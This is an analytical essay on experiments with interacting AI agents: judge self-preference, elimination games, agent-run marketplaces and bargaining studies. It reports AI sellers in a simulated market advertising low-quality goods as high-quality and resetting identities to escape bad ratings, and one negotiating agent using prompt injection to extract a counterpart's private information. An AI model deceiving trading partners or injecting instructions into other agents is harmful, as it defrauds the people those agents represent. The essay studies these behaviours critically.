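The label that replaces a name can also affect judgments. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, gpt-oss-120b was most suspicious of a piece of code when it was attributed to "an external assistant", which has no reputation. Leaving out the source entirely, as Choi, Zhu and Li did, is probably safer than inventing a neutral one.

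Models may still favour their own work when names are hidden. The company behind PeerRank repeated the procedure in July 2026 with five models, which wrote a new exam of 100 questions. MemClaw's *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited* (2026) reports that under blind grading GPT-5.6 gave its own answers 9.29 on average, while the other models gave them 7.98. GPT-5.6 was also the most generous judge of other models' answers, but it scored them only about 0.3 points higher than the average judge did, so generosity explains only part of the gap. It may have recognised its own style, which newer models can do with some prose, or it may have judged the answers by the same standards and beliefs that produced them. In the second case, a wrong answer would look right to it whoever wrote it.

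*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports the view that blind self-preference can be misleading. In a task designed to remove stylistic clues, most judges scored their own selections higher, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. Labels still affected scores after these adjustments. Judges most often raised the score of anything labelled as their own and lowered the score of anything labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had produced it. In the debates, by contrast, most agents gave more weight to the answer labelled as a peer's. Agents can apparently overrate their own work when grading it and still abandon it too easily when a peer disagrees.

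### What hiding a name can cost

The main argument against masking is that a name can be useful evidence. The two partners from the first section get maths problems right 60% and 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 48% of problems, only the stronger on 32%, only the weaker on 12%, and neither on 8%. If the pair can tell from names which partner is stronger, they can always use that partner's answer and score 80%. Without names, and with no other way to choose, they would have to pick at random when they disagree and score 70%.

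But the partners can also read each other's arguments. When exactly one of them gets a problem right, it is the stronger partner 73% of the time (32 out of 44). If an agent can pick the better argument more often than that, it will do better by judging the arguments without names than by always following the stronger partner. An ideal agent would use both, giving the name more weight when the arguments are hard to tell apart. Masking names therefore makes most sense when agents can evaluate each other's work, or when they misuse names, as the groups that split along family lines did.

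Choi, Zhu and Li accept that identity can be a useful guide when agents really differ in expertise, and they tried to test whether masking loses this benefit. On the medical questions, they compared how often Qwen2.5 7B agents deferred to a peer with a "Doctor" persona and to one with a general "Assistant" persona. Masking cut deference to the Doctor from 52% to 35% and to the Assistant from 64% to 43%, about a third in both cases.

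This doesn't measure the harm of removing a useful name, because the two personas were about equally accurate, at roughly 80%. The debate prompt printed in the paper also doesn't mention the peer's persona, so the agents may not have known which peer was the doctor. Choi, Zhu and Li say that studying this question would require larger and more realistic gaps in expertise.

The other two studies don't measure whether removing names makes judges less accurate either. Dietrich's study can't, because its political statements have no answer key. Margalit and colleagues checked their grades against an answer key and found that blind scores tracked accuracy closely, with correlations of 0.90 on 264 questions about common misconceptions and 0.87 on 611 school maths problems. This shows that judges can identify good work without names, but not whether names would have made the grades better or worse,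 because the judges never graded these answers with names attached.

The closest evidence is that true family names lowered the success of Del Giudice and colleagues' mixed groups on the science questions, even though the names could have helped them choose a skilled leader. The harm from the divisions that the names caused outweighed any benefit from what the names revealed about skill. But those agents had to elect a leader, and a pair that only has to choose between two answers has much less opportunity to form factions.

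## Who gets voted out in elimination games

In an elimination game, players vote each other out until one wins, so each agent has a reason to remove the strongest rival if it can identify that rival. Agents had no such reason in the Exclusion game that Del Giudice and colleagues used, because the whole group won or lost together.

### The rules of Agent Island

Murphy (2026) ran 999 games among 49 models in *Agent Island*, with rules that follow the television show *Survivor*. Seven different models play each game under meaningless names such as PXBB. In each of five elimination rounds, every player picks another for a private chat and then tells the whole group why it should stay in. Each player then votes in secret to remove someone and gives a reason. The player with the most votes leaves, and a random draw settles ties. The two finalists make a last pitch, and the eliminated players vote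 for the winner.

The players an agent helps to remove later sit on the jury, so attacking every strong rival is risky. Murphy's funding proposal for *Agent Island*, which covers an earlier five-player version, describes a good player as one who survives the votes without alienating the jurors who will decide the final.

Murphy gives each model a skill score and assumes that:

chance of winning = player's skill / sum of all players' skills

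Every model starts with an assumed skill of 1, and beating strong opponents raises its score more than beating weak ones. GPT-5.5 leads with 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 2.86. The lead is clear, although GPT-5.5's 95% interval is wide, from 3.73 to 7.97. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 played five models with a skill of 1, the scores would total 13.74, so GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/13.74, or 41%, of the time, GPT-5.2 23% and each of the others 7%.

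The formula also shows how much a weaker player could gain by removing the leader. Suppose a player with a skill of 1 faces GPT-5.5 and five others with a skill of 1. Its chance of winning is 1/11.64, or 8.6%. If the group votes out one of the average players, its chance rises to only 9.4%. If the group votes out GPT-5.5, it rises to 16.7%. (This stretches the formula a little, since Murphy fitted it to the results of full seven-player games.)

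### Do strong players leave early?

Murphy doesn't report when strong and weak players were eliminated. The skill scores can't show this either, because they depend only on who won, so a model eliminated first counts the same as one that loses the final by one vote.

A model has to reach the final to win, so its win rate is the minimum share of games in which it survived to the end. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, so it reached the final in at least 45% of them. If votes were random, a player would reach the final in two games out of seven, or 29%. GPT-5.2 won 77 of its 249 games, or 31%, and presumably reached the final more often than that. The other players therefore did not reliably vote out the strongest models.

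The other players may still have tried to vote out strong models. A strong model could attract more hostile votes than an average one and talk its way out of elimination. Using wins to measure strength is also somewhat circular, because a model can't win this game without surviving. It would be better to measure strength outside the game, for example with standard benchmarks, and compare it with the round in which each model left. Murphy has published the logs, which record every vote, reason and elimination, so other researchers could do this.

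The ranking is a rough version of that test. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model, is 42nd of 49, and the newer Kimi K2.5 is 23rd. If groups regularly voted out the most capable models, older ones would probably rank higher.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) found a similar pattern with ten mostly small models and 22 games. Two of the games involve eliminating players, and one of those ends with a jury vote. The models' ranking in these two games correlated at 0.88 with their ranking in games such as Werewolf, where players try to work out who is on a secret team. Models that were good at other social games were not at a disadvantage when players could vote them out. But the ranking for the elimination games was the least stable of any group of games. Rankings from random halves of the data agreed at only 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

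### Reasons for voting without names

Murphy prints long extracts from one game, in which players mostly said they were voting against weakness. In the first round, XTFR proposed a pact with ZJLW to vote to eliminate whoever made the weakest or most evasive pitch. In the third round, three of the five remaining players voted to eliminate QSZX, who they said was spreading suspicion instead of offering concrete standards. FDDZ came closest to targeting a strong rival, though it was judging influence more than skill. It voted to eliminate ZJLW for holding together the alliance that was attacking FDDZ's ally.

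Agents can also single out a strong player without knowing its name. In lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark*, models from early 2025 played a similar game in groups of eight, labelled P1 to P8, so they could judge each other only by how they played. In one game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to turn on its closest ally, P8, because it was "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". In another, DeepSeek R1 urged a partner to eliminate P2 because the jury would like P2 better than either of them.

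Other agents wanted to drop weak partners. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ended an alliance with a player that kept losing track of the game. This is compatible with being wary of strong allies, since a strong ally is useful in the early votes and becomes a problem only near the end. An agent that waits too long to turn on its ally may lose to it in the final, which could help explain why GPT-5.5 reached the final so often.

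lechmazur chose the quotes because they were entertaining, so they don't show how common this behaviour is. The benchmark also counts how often each model goes out first, but a high count is hard to interpret. As the project's description points out, a model might go out early because it is bad at forming alliances or because its strategy looks threatening.

### Jurors and finalists from the same maker

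Murphy also tested whether jurors favour finalists from their own maker. A simple count of votes would be misleading because some makers' models are more popular with everyone. OpenAI finalists, for example, got about 61% of the votes of jurors from other makers, so an OpenAI juror could vote for one without favouring its own side. Murphy therefore used a regression that allows for this:

chance of a juror's vote = usual support for the finalist's maker + extra support if the juror has the same maker

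The regression covers only finals between models from different makers and includes 3,601 juror-finalist pairs. Jurors' extra support for a finalist from their own maker was 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 11.8. No model appears twice in a game, so jurors could not vote for copies of themselves. A second regression estimated the extra support separately for each maker.

| Finalist's maker | Extra support from jurors with the same maker, in points | 95% interval |
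|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | +10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | +7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| Others | +3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |

Murphy writes that the effect is concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI, but only OpenAI's is clearly above zero. Google's interval is so wide that its true effect could be as large as OpenAI's or zero.

An effect of this size can change who wins. If each of the five jurors independently has a 60% chance of backing a finalist, the finalist wins 68% of the time. If one of those jurors comes from the finalist's maker and its chance of backing the finalist rises to 76%, the finalist wins 74% of the time. Some of a model's skill score may therefore reflect how many models from the same maker were in its games. Murphy acknowledges that the result calls the scoring method into question, because it assumes that a model's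 skill doesn't depend on who else is playing.

### How favouritism could arise without names

The jurors couldn't see model names, but they had read the finalists' messages for five rounds and may have recognised a related model's style. If recognition were the main cause of the favouritism, the models best at it should show the most favouritism. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude models were far better at naming a text's maker than GPT-6.1 Sol was, yet in Murphy's games Anthropic's jurors showed little or no favouritism and OpenAI's showed the most. This comparison isn't decisive, because the tests used newer models than most of those in the games. Claude models might also recognise a related model and still not favour it.

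Shared taste is a simpler explanation, and it may also lead models to overrate their own work in blind grading. A juror could prefer a related finalist's pitch without suspecting that they are related. In the game that Murphy prints, both finalists asked for votes because their play had been consistent and "auditable", which would appeal most to jurors that value those qualities. Shared taste could also lead similar agents to form alliances earlier in the game, which the juror later honours.

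Part of the effect may reflect the finalist's strength rather than favouritism. Murphy's regression adjusts for the average popularity of each maker's finalists, but not for the strength of a particular finalist. An OpenAI finalist faces more OpenAI jurors when more OpenAI models have entered the game, and a finalist that has outlasted several of them is probably strong. Jurors from every maker might then prefer it, but the regression would count some of that preference as loyalty. Comparing jurors within the same final would avoid this problem.

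Similar wording can also make players look suspicious. In the third round of the printed game, QSZX noticed that PXBB and XTFR were using nearly identical phrases and accused them of secretly coordinating, although PXBB's pitch had openly said that the two had agreed on a voting rule. QSZX still got the most votes that round. Players in these games talk in private and pick up each other's language, so similar phrasing is poor evidence that two players have the same maker.

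### When the players can see names

The AI Roundtable, run by the company Opper, asks several models a question and publishes their votes and reasons. Some users have asked the models to vote each other out by name. Each result comes from a single run, so these polls illustrate how agents reason about names but can't show how often models target a particular model.

In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 8 models*, GPT received five of the eight votes. Four of the five voters described it as dominant, widely known or a major competitor. They had no record of play to judge by, so they inferred from GPT's fame and market position that it was a threat. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, cited GPT's "massive user base", which is weak evidence of how well GPT plays an elimination game. The fifth voter, Sonar Pro, objected to the game and called its vote for GPT neutral.

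Reputation can also count against weak or little-known models. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 6 models*, Grok again voted against ChatGPT as the market leader, but GPT-5.4 voted against Grok as the weakest player. Claude Opus 4.6 voted against Kimi because it was one of the least known, and GLM 5 voted against itself for much the same reason. Grok was eliminated with three of the six votes.

Several of these votes were guesses about how others would vote. Claude chose Kimi partly because it expected other models to do so. In the eight-model poll, GPT-5.4 chose Grok because it thought Grok was prominent enough for others to agree on, and Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed Grok only so that everyone would have one target. A well-known name is easy for voters to agree on, so an agent may lose because it is famous, even if nobody thinks it is especially skilled. When names are hidden, players have to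 agree on a target by talking.

In Opper's longer game, the voting record gradually became more important. In the first round, *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, Kimi K2.5 initially wanted to remove GPT-5.4 as the strongest player. GPT-5.4 argued that this was premature and that Grok was too unpredictable to form alliances with. Grok was voted out five to one, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.4.

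By the fourth round (Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 3 models*), the remaining players could see three rounds of votes. Claude Opus 4.6 voted to eliminate itself, arguing that Claude was the most dangerous player left because it had been on the winning side every time. It may have lost track of which player it was, since in the first round it had sent itself a secret message proposing an alliance. Sonar Pro also voted to eliminate Claude, but it counted three first-round votes against Claude when there had been one. Kimi's response timed out, so those two votes were enough to eliminate Claude.

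Kimi then beat Sonar 4–0 in the final, Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 4 models*. All four jurors praised Kimi for always voting with the majority. The two finalists were among the least famous players, as one would expect if fame had made the others targets, but another run might have ended differently. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 5 models*, a separate version of the second round, the players split their votes equally between GPT, as the biggest threat, and Sonar, as easy to remove. Nobody voted for Gemini, which had been eliminated in the second round of the longer game.

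Peer Arena, a project by Oddbit, is better suited to measuring the effect of names because it runs games both with and without telling the models which models they are talking to. Limitless' podcast episode *Testing AI Morality in Competitive Social Games* describes 298 games with 17 models, five to a game. The models debate for five rounds and then vote in secret for the one that should survive, after a prompt tells them that the others will be shut down.

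Comparing the two versions would show how names affect votes, but not necessarily whether agents target strong rivals. Peer Arena's players vote for whom to keep, so a reputation for strength could win a player votes instead of making it a target. Players can also vote for themselves, so an analyst would have to separate those votes from the rest. To find out whether players were reacting to a player's name or to how it played, an experimenter would need a third version with false names.

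## Strong and weak agents bargaining in Anthropic's office markets

In bargaining, unlike in elimination games, it is weak counterparts that are worth targeting. Project Deal, the Anthropic market where the lab-grown ruby was for sale, tested what happens when strong and weak agents trade real goods. The stronger model got better prices, but probably without identifying which counterparts were weak.

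### One market, run four times

Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking with their owners.

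Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The 186 deals from one of the all-Opus runs, worth just over $4,000 in total, determined what people actually exchanged.

Since the models were assigned at random, Opus's owners having better things to sell can't explain its results. The table shows Anthropic's estimates. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

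| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | Two mixed runs |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 | Two mixed runs |
| Selling price, items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other | +$3.64 | 0.011 | 44 items |
| Selling price, adjusted for the buyer's model | +$2.68 | 0.030 | 782 deals in all four runs |
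| Price paid as buyer, adjusted for the seller's model | −$2.45 | 0.015 | 782 deals in all four runs |

The last two rows come from one regression:

price = usual price of the item + adjustment for the run + $2.68 if Opus is selling − $2.45 if Opus is buying

For an item that one Haiku agent would sell to another for $20, this gives the following prices:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
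| Haiku sells | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| Opus sells | $22.68 | $20.23 |

Two Opus agents trade at almost the same price as two Haiku agents, because their advantages cancel out. An owner gets a worse price only when their agent is weaker than the other side's. The difference between the best and worst positions is $5.13, about a quarter of the average price of $20.05.

In the real run, the average person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. Being represented by Haiku in a market full of Opus agents would have cost someone with that many deals about $14. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes losses of a similar size in simulated sales, where weaker selling agents made up to 14% less profit than evenly matched ones.

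### Why the 30% gap is misleading

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The two averages cover different items, and items in this market ranged from a bag of ping-pong balls to a snowboard, so the 30% difference doesn't show that Opus charged weak buyers more for the same goods.

Suppose lamps always sell for $10 and bikes for $50, whoever is buying. If bikes make up 22% of Opus buyers' purchases and 35% of Haiku buyers' purchases, the average prices are $18.80 and $24.00. The different mix of purchases would produce almost the whole reported gap, even though neither group paid more for the same item.

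The regression avoids this problem by comparing each item with itself. It estimates that having Haiku rather than Opus as the buyer adds $2.45 to the price, less than half the raw $5.55 gap. In the $20 example, that is a markup of 12% rather than 30%.

The same-item estimates are safer than the raw gap, but they have limits. They use only the 161 items that sold at least twice. The agents also chose their own trading partners, so Opus may have got a higher price partly by finding a keener buyer. Anthropic acknowledges that this could inflate the estimates. On the other hand, comparing identical items leaves out any harm from buying the wrong ones. If Haiku was more easily talked into expensive purchases, some of the raw gap reflects a real weakness that the regression removes.

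### What the owners noticed

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs and asked them to rank them, without saying which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. On a seven-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with individual Opus deals only 0.2 points higher than with Haiku deals, a difference that could easily be chance.

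Anthropic's survey is too small to establish its conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anywhere from about 40% to 80% of people preferring Opus. The participants were also comparing whole bundles of goods, and getting an item they wanted probably mattered more to them than saving $2.

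The average fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 was an even deal. If the two ends stood for buyer and seller, these averages would hide any advantage Opus had in both roles, because its good deals as a seller would push the rating one way and its good deals as a buyer would push it the other. Separate averages for buying and selling would show whether Opus had such an advantage.

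### A skill gap without targeting

Anthropic's account of the set-up doesn't mention any way for an agent to learn which model its counterpart was. The agents got their instructions from interviews with their owners and posted under names such as "rowan's agent". Writing style would have been a poor way to tell one Claude model from another, especially when an owner had asked for a persona, as Rowan did in requesting an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy.

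Opus therefore probably had no label to rely on, and at least part of its advantage did not depend on identifying weak counterparts. Opus opened the ruby at $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku let a buyer talk its price down from $40 to $35. Everyone saw Opus's opening price, so it could not have been aimed at a weak buyer, and neither seller had to judge the buyers to get its result.

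The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. In an all-Opus run, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled at the midpoint of $65. Splitting the difference this way favors whichever agent opens with the more ambitious price.

A seller can charge buyers different prices while treating them the same way. Suppose it opens at $90 and drops its price by $10 each round until the buyer accepts. Two buyers are each willing to pay up to $75. One accepts the first price below its limit and pays $70. The other waits two more rounds and pays $50. The first buyer pays $20 more because it bargains less skillfully, and the seller may not have judged either buyer's ability.

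Project Deal's regression can't detect targeting, because it assumes that Haiku buyers pay the same extra amount to every seller. If Opus sellers were targeting Haiku buyers, those buyers would pay them an additional premium. The regression's estimate of the extra amount is $2.45, with a standard error of about $1. The standard error for the additional premium would be roughly double that, so a premium below about $4 would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

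Even a clear premium could arise because Opus is better at exploiting quick concessions. False labels would give stronger evidence, for example if an Opus seller bargained harder with an Opus buyer after reading that the buyer was Haiku. Another test would use a scripted buyer that concedes quickly on one item and then asks about an unrelated one. A higher opening price on the second item would show that the seller had formed a view of the buyer, rather than just reacting to its last offer. A third test would check whether Opus approaches Haiku agents more often than chance when several agents want the same item.

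An agent's private reasoning could help explain such results but couldn't replace them. When Cosentino and colleagues made negotiating agents spell out what they wanted in return for each concession, the agents' individual moves looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Likewise, a seller that writes "this buyer is weak" in its private reasoning may still fail to get a better price.

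### Do strong agents treat weak ones differently?

Project Deal had only two models and too few deals to compare every pairing closely. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 simulated negotiations among five models from 2025. Every model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Each of the 25 buyer-seller pairings covered the same 600 products, so differences between pairings don't come from different goods.

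The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. The seller posted a price first, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds. All the agents had the same prompt template, which covered the agent's role, limits, item and tools, and included advice on tactics such as opening ambitiously and making smaller and smaller concessions. The prompt did not mention the opponent's model.

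In 400 of the 600 cases, a deal could benefit both sides. Bergemann and colleagues measured how the buyer and seller divided the gain. If a seller would accept $900 and a buyer would pay $1,200, the gain is $300, and a price of $1,050 gives each side half. The table shows the buyer's percentage of the gain, and the seller got the rest.

| Buyer | o3 selling | Gemini 2.5 Pro selling | GPT-4.1 selling | Gemini 2.5 Flash selling | DeepSeek V3 selling |
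|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8 | 36.6 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 16.8 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 36.5 |

OpenAI's o3 was the best model as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it took 88.4% of the gain when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 67.7% when the buyer was another copy of o3. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which a seller makes a series of offers to find out how much each buyer will pay. On average, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than they did. This gave buyers that resisted plenty of room to bring the price down, and o3 still closed 95.6% of its sales.

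But the table gives little sign that o3 was especially hard on weak buyers, since Flash did badly against everyone. A simple model in which each buyer's skill and each seller's skill adds or subtracts a fixed number of points comes within about four points of all 25 results. It predicts that Flash would get 10.2% of the gain when buying from o3, slightly less than the 11.6% it got. If o3 had been especially hard on weak buyers, Flash would have got less than predicted.

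The comparison depends on the choice of scale. Proportionally, Flash got 36% as much as o3 did when buying from o3, but 59% as much when buying from DeepSeek. But the same sequence of offers could produce that pattern if Flash accepted earlier. Flash conceded more per round than any other model in the deals it made as a buyer.

Strong pressure had a clearer effect in the other 200 cases, where the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side. When o3 was buying, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of these cases (23 negotiations) and Flash did so in 9.5% (19). Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 3.5%, DeepSeek in 0.5% and o3 never. With every other buyer, sellers went below their minimum in at most 0.4% of cases on average.

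Bergemann and colleagues write that weaker sellers gave in while stronger ones resisted. DeepSeek doesn't fit that account, since it resisted almost perfectly but got a smaller share of the gain than any other seller. An agent can haggle poorly and still be reliable about its limits. To exploit weak agents, an opponent would need to know how each one was weak, which a single ranking of capability wouldn't show.

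These losses fit the definition of exploitation as an outcome, because o3 gained from its opponents' mistakes. They don't show that o3 looked for sellers likely to make mistakes, since it could have pressed every seller equally and only some gave way. Agents can also break their limits without facing a strong opponent. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900.

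*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a smaller comparison of newer models, covers 1,440 supply-chain negotiations between GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Only three ended in an irrational agreement, and Qwen was the seller in all three, twice against GPT and once against Gemini. Three cases are too few to say much about these models, but they suggest a weakness in Qwen as a seller rather than a predatory buyer.

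### The book market and the effect of instructions

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard seemed to achieve little. Aggressive sellers were no more likely to sell an item, and though they got about $6 more for what they sold, this was mostly because they had asked for more in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

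Anthropic assigned the models at random, but not the instructions. People who wanted a tough agent may have had different goods from other participants, and Claude had to decide from the interviews who counted as aggressive. So the evidence that instructions don't matter was weaker than the evidence that models do.

Anthropic's second market, *Project Swap* (2026), dealt with this by re-running every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Employees in six offices had each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their tastes, and their agents had then pitched and traded the books on an open floor. The choice of model again had more effect on how well an agent negotiated than its instructions did.

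The instructions still had some effect. Agents told to be tough and unsentimental had a slight advantage, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their owners had ranked lower, so that every agent would bring one home. A counterpart, or an analyst who counts only outcomes, may mistake this generosity with the owner's interests for weakness.

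Better bargaining also couldn't make up for poor information about the owner. To check how well the agents understood their owners after the chat, Anthropic had both rank ten books. An agent and its owner agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because they traded badly. In Project Deal, an agent with the same problem bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

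More elaborate instructions may matter more than a request to be tough. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which people designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents, then ran over 180,000 negotiations between the agents. They found that principles from human negotiation theory remained crucial. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did, which Anthropic notes is in tension with its own result. But good advice doesn't make models equal. When Bergemann and colleagues gave all five models the same expert tactics, the models' share of the gain as buyers still ranged from 24% to 47%.

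One agent in the competition came closer to deliberately exploiting a weakness. It tried to get its counterpart to reveal private information through prompt injection, which is text designed to make another model follow hidden or unauthorised instructions. This doesn't show that the agent had judged that particular counterpart to be weak, and the idea may have come from the person who wrote its prompt.

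凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is considering how wary its agents should be of other AI negotiators. The company reportedly wants them to be sceptical but not paranoid, and is studying what norms should apply when models bargain with each other.

### A small model can be a strong bargainer

An agent that targeted weak counterparts by name could easily pick the wrong ones, because bargaining skill depends heavily on training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained specifically to negotiate as a buyer. It scored 0.77 on new cases of the kind it had trained on, nearly twice the score of GPT-5.4, the best of the models without that training. Kimi K2 Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.34.

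Bergemann and colleagues also improved a small model's bargaining skill without changing its size. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, on examples of negotiation. When it was the buyer against GPT-4.1, its share of the gain rose from 22% to 41%. Its share also rose from 11% to 36% against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training. A seller that knew only the name "Qwen3-8B" could not tell which version it was facing.

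Training didn't always make a model a better trader overall. The same method raised the 14-billion-parameter version's share in completed deals as a seller to GPT-4.1 from 39% to 58%, but the proportion of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 97% to 49%. Counting failed negotiations as zero, its average share fell from 38% to 29%, so its owner would have earned more with the earlier version, even though a buyer would find the trained one tougher.

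## How agents use ratings and past conduct

A record of a model's past deals might show whether someone has retrained it to bargain harder, which its name doesn't reveal. A record can be evidence of honesty, skill or both. For example, a seller's ratings might show that it describes its goods accurately but not whether it will lower its price. In four experiments from 2026 that tested records of honesty or cooperation, every agent was able to behave well, so its record reflected its choices and not its skill.

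### A market where sellers can lie about quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, over ten rounds. Each seller chooses what quality to make and what quality to advertise. The platform fixes the price for each advertised quality. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, and they learn the true quality only after paying.

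| Seller makes | Seller advertises | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $6 | −$4 |
| High quality | Low quality | −$1 | $9 |

To measure intent, the researchers interviewed every seller in every round. Each question described a weakness in the rating system and offered two answers, one of which exploited the weakness. The interviews didn't enter the sellers' memories, so they couldn't affect later rounds.

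| Weakness | The exploiting answer | How often sellers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | Sell low quality, since the market is about to close | 100% |
| New identity | Drop a bad record and start again | 63.4% |
| Opening period | Sell low quality while buyers have no history to go on | 43.4% |
| Cheaply built trust | Cut prices to gain a high rating quickly | 23.2% |
| Delayed ratings | Act dishonestly before the bad ratings appear | 16.2% |

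Lei and colleagues conclude that the sellers exploit these weaknesses without explicit instruction. But the questions spelled out each exploit, so the answers don't show that a seller would have thought of it unprompted. Some questions also described situations the seller wasn't in. The question about a new identity told every seller that it had many negative reviews because of past fraud. The one about easily built trust asked about cutting prices, which sellers in this market couldn't do, and a shop that cuts prices to win customers isn't necessarily dishonest. The answers are better evidence that GPT-4o can tell when a reputation stops being valuable, since every seller was willing to cheat in an imagined last round but few were during a short delay.

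### Whether the sellers did what they said

The sellers cheated, but less than their answers suggested. In the runs with interviews, 26% of the items they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. They also reset their identities 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. In another set of runs under the same rules, they mislabelled only 13% of items.

The last round is the clearest test, because every seller had said it would switch to low quality then. If all ten had done so and spent their whole budgets, they would have listed 90 low-quality items. In the second set of runs, the average number of low-quality items, honestly labelled or not, stayed between 10 and 13 per round from the second round on. At least 13 high-quality items were on sale in every round. Cheating did not rise sharply at the end, although sellers that mislabelled goods reasoned about deception more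 often in rounds eight to ten.

In the second set of runs, mislabelled goods made up 13% of sales but 23% of profits. Even so, the sellers were far from maximising profit. A seller could earn $54 per round by mislabelling nine low-quality items, or $16 by honestly selling four high-quality ones. The average seller earned $12.34, so most would have earned more by spending their whole budget on high-quality goods and labelling them honestly.

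A bad rating also never lost a seller any sales, because the buyers had plenty of money and bought every item on sale. A seller therefore gained nothing by resetting its identity, and probably lost a round of sales by doing so, since the prompt allowed only one action per round. Buying everything made sense on average, because about 82% of items advertised as high-quality were genuine and the average one gained its buyer about $2.60. But buyers should still have refused items advertised as high-quality from any seller that was likely to cheat more than half the time.

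The sellers didn't know that their ratings had no effect. They had read in their prompt that a higher rating might attract more buyers, and some may have stayed honest to protect their rating. The experiment therefore shows how sellers behave when they believe that ratings matter, but it provides little evidence about whether ratings can discipline them.

Lei and colleagues also tried a market in which a seller could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and a seller caught lying lost the deposit, turning its $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, lying earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 profit from honest selling when p is above a quarter. Mislabelled items fell from 46 to 14 per run, and the average seller's profit rose to $16.25 per round.

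Incentives alone don't explain this improvement. The deposit was optional and buyers bought everything anyway, so a seller could have lied without making a deposit and kept the full $6. The deposit rules may have made sellers think more about honesty, or sellers may have wrongly expected buyers to avoid goods without a deposit.

In another test, sellers could chat with each other, and the researchers began the chat with news of higher fees, a price war or an urgent debt payment. In the market without deposits, mislabelling fell to between 7 and 10 items per run, although the researchers had expected financial pressure to encourage fraud. The earlier runs had no chat, so it isn't clear whether the news or the chat caused the drop.

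### Reputation works less well than repeated play

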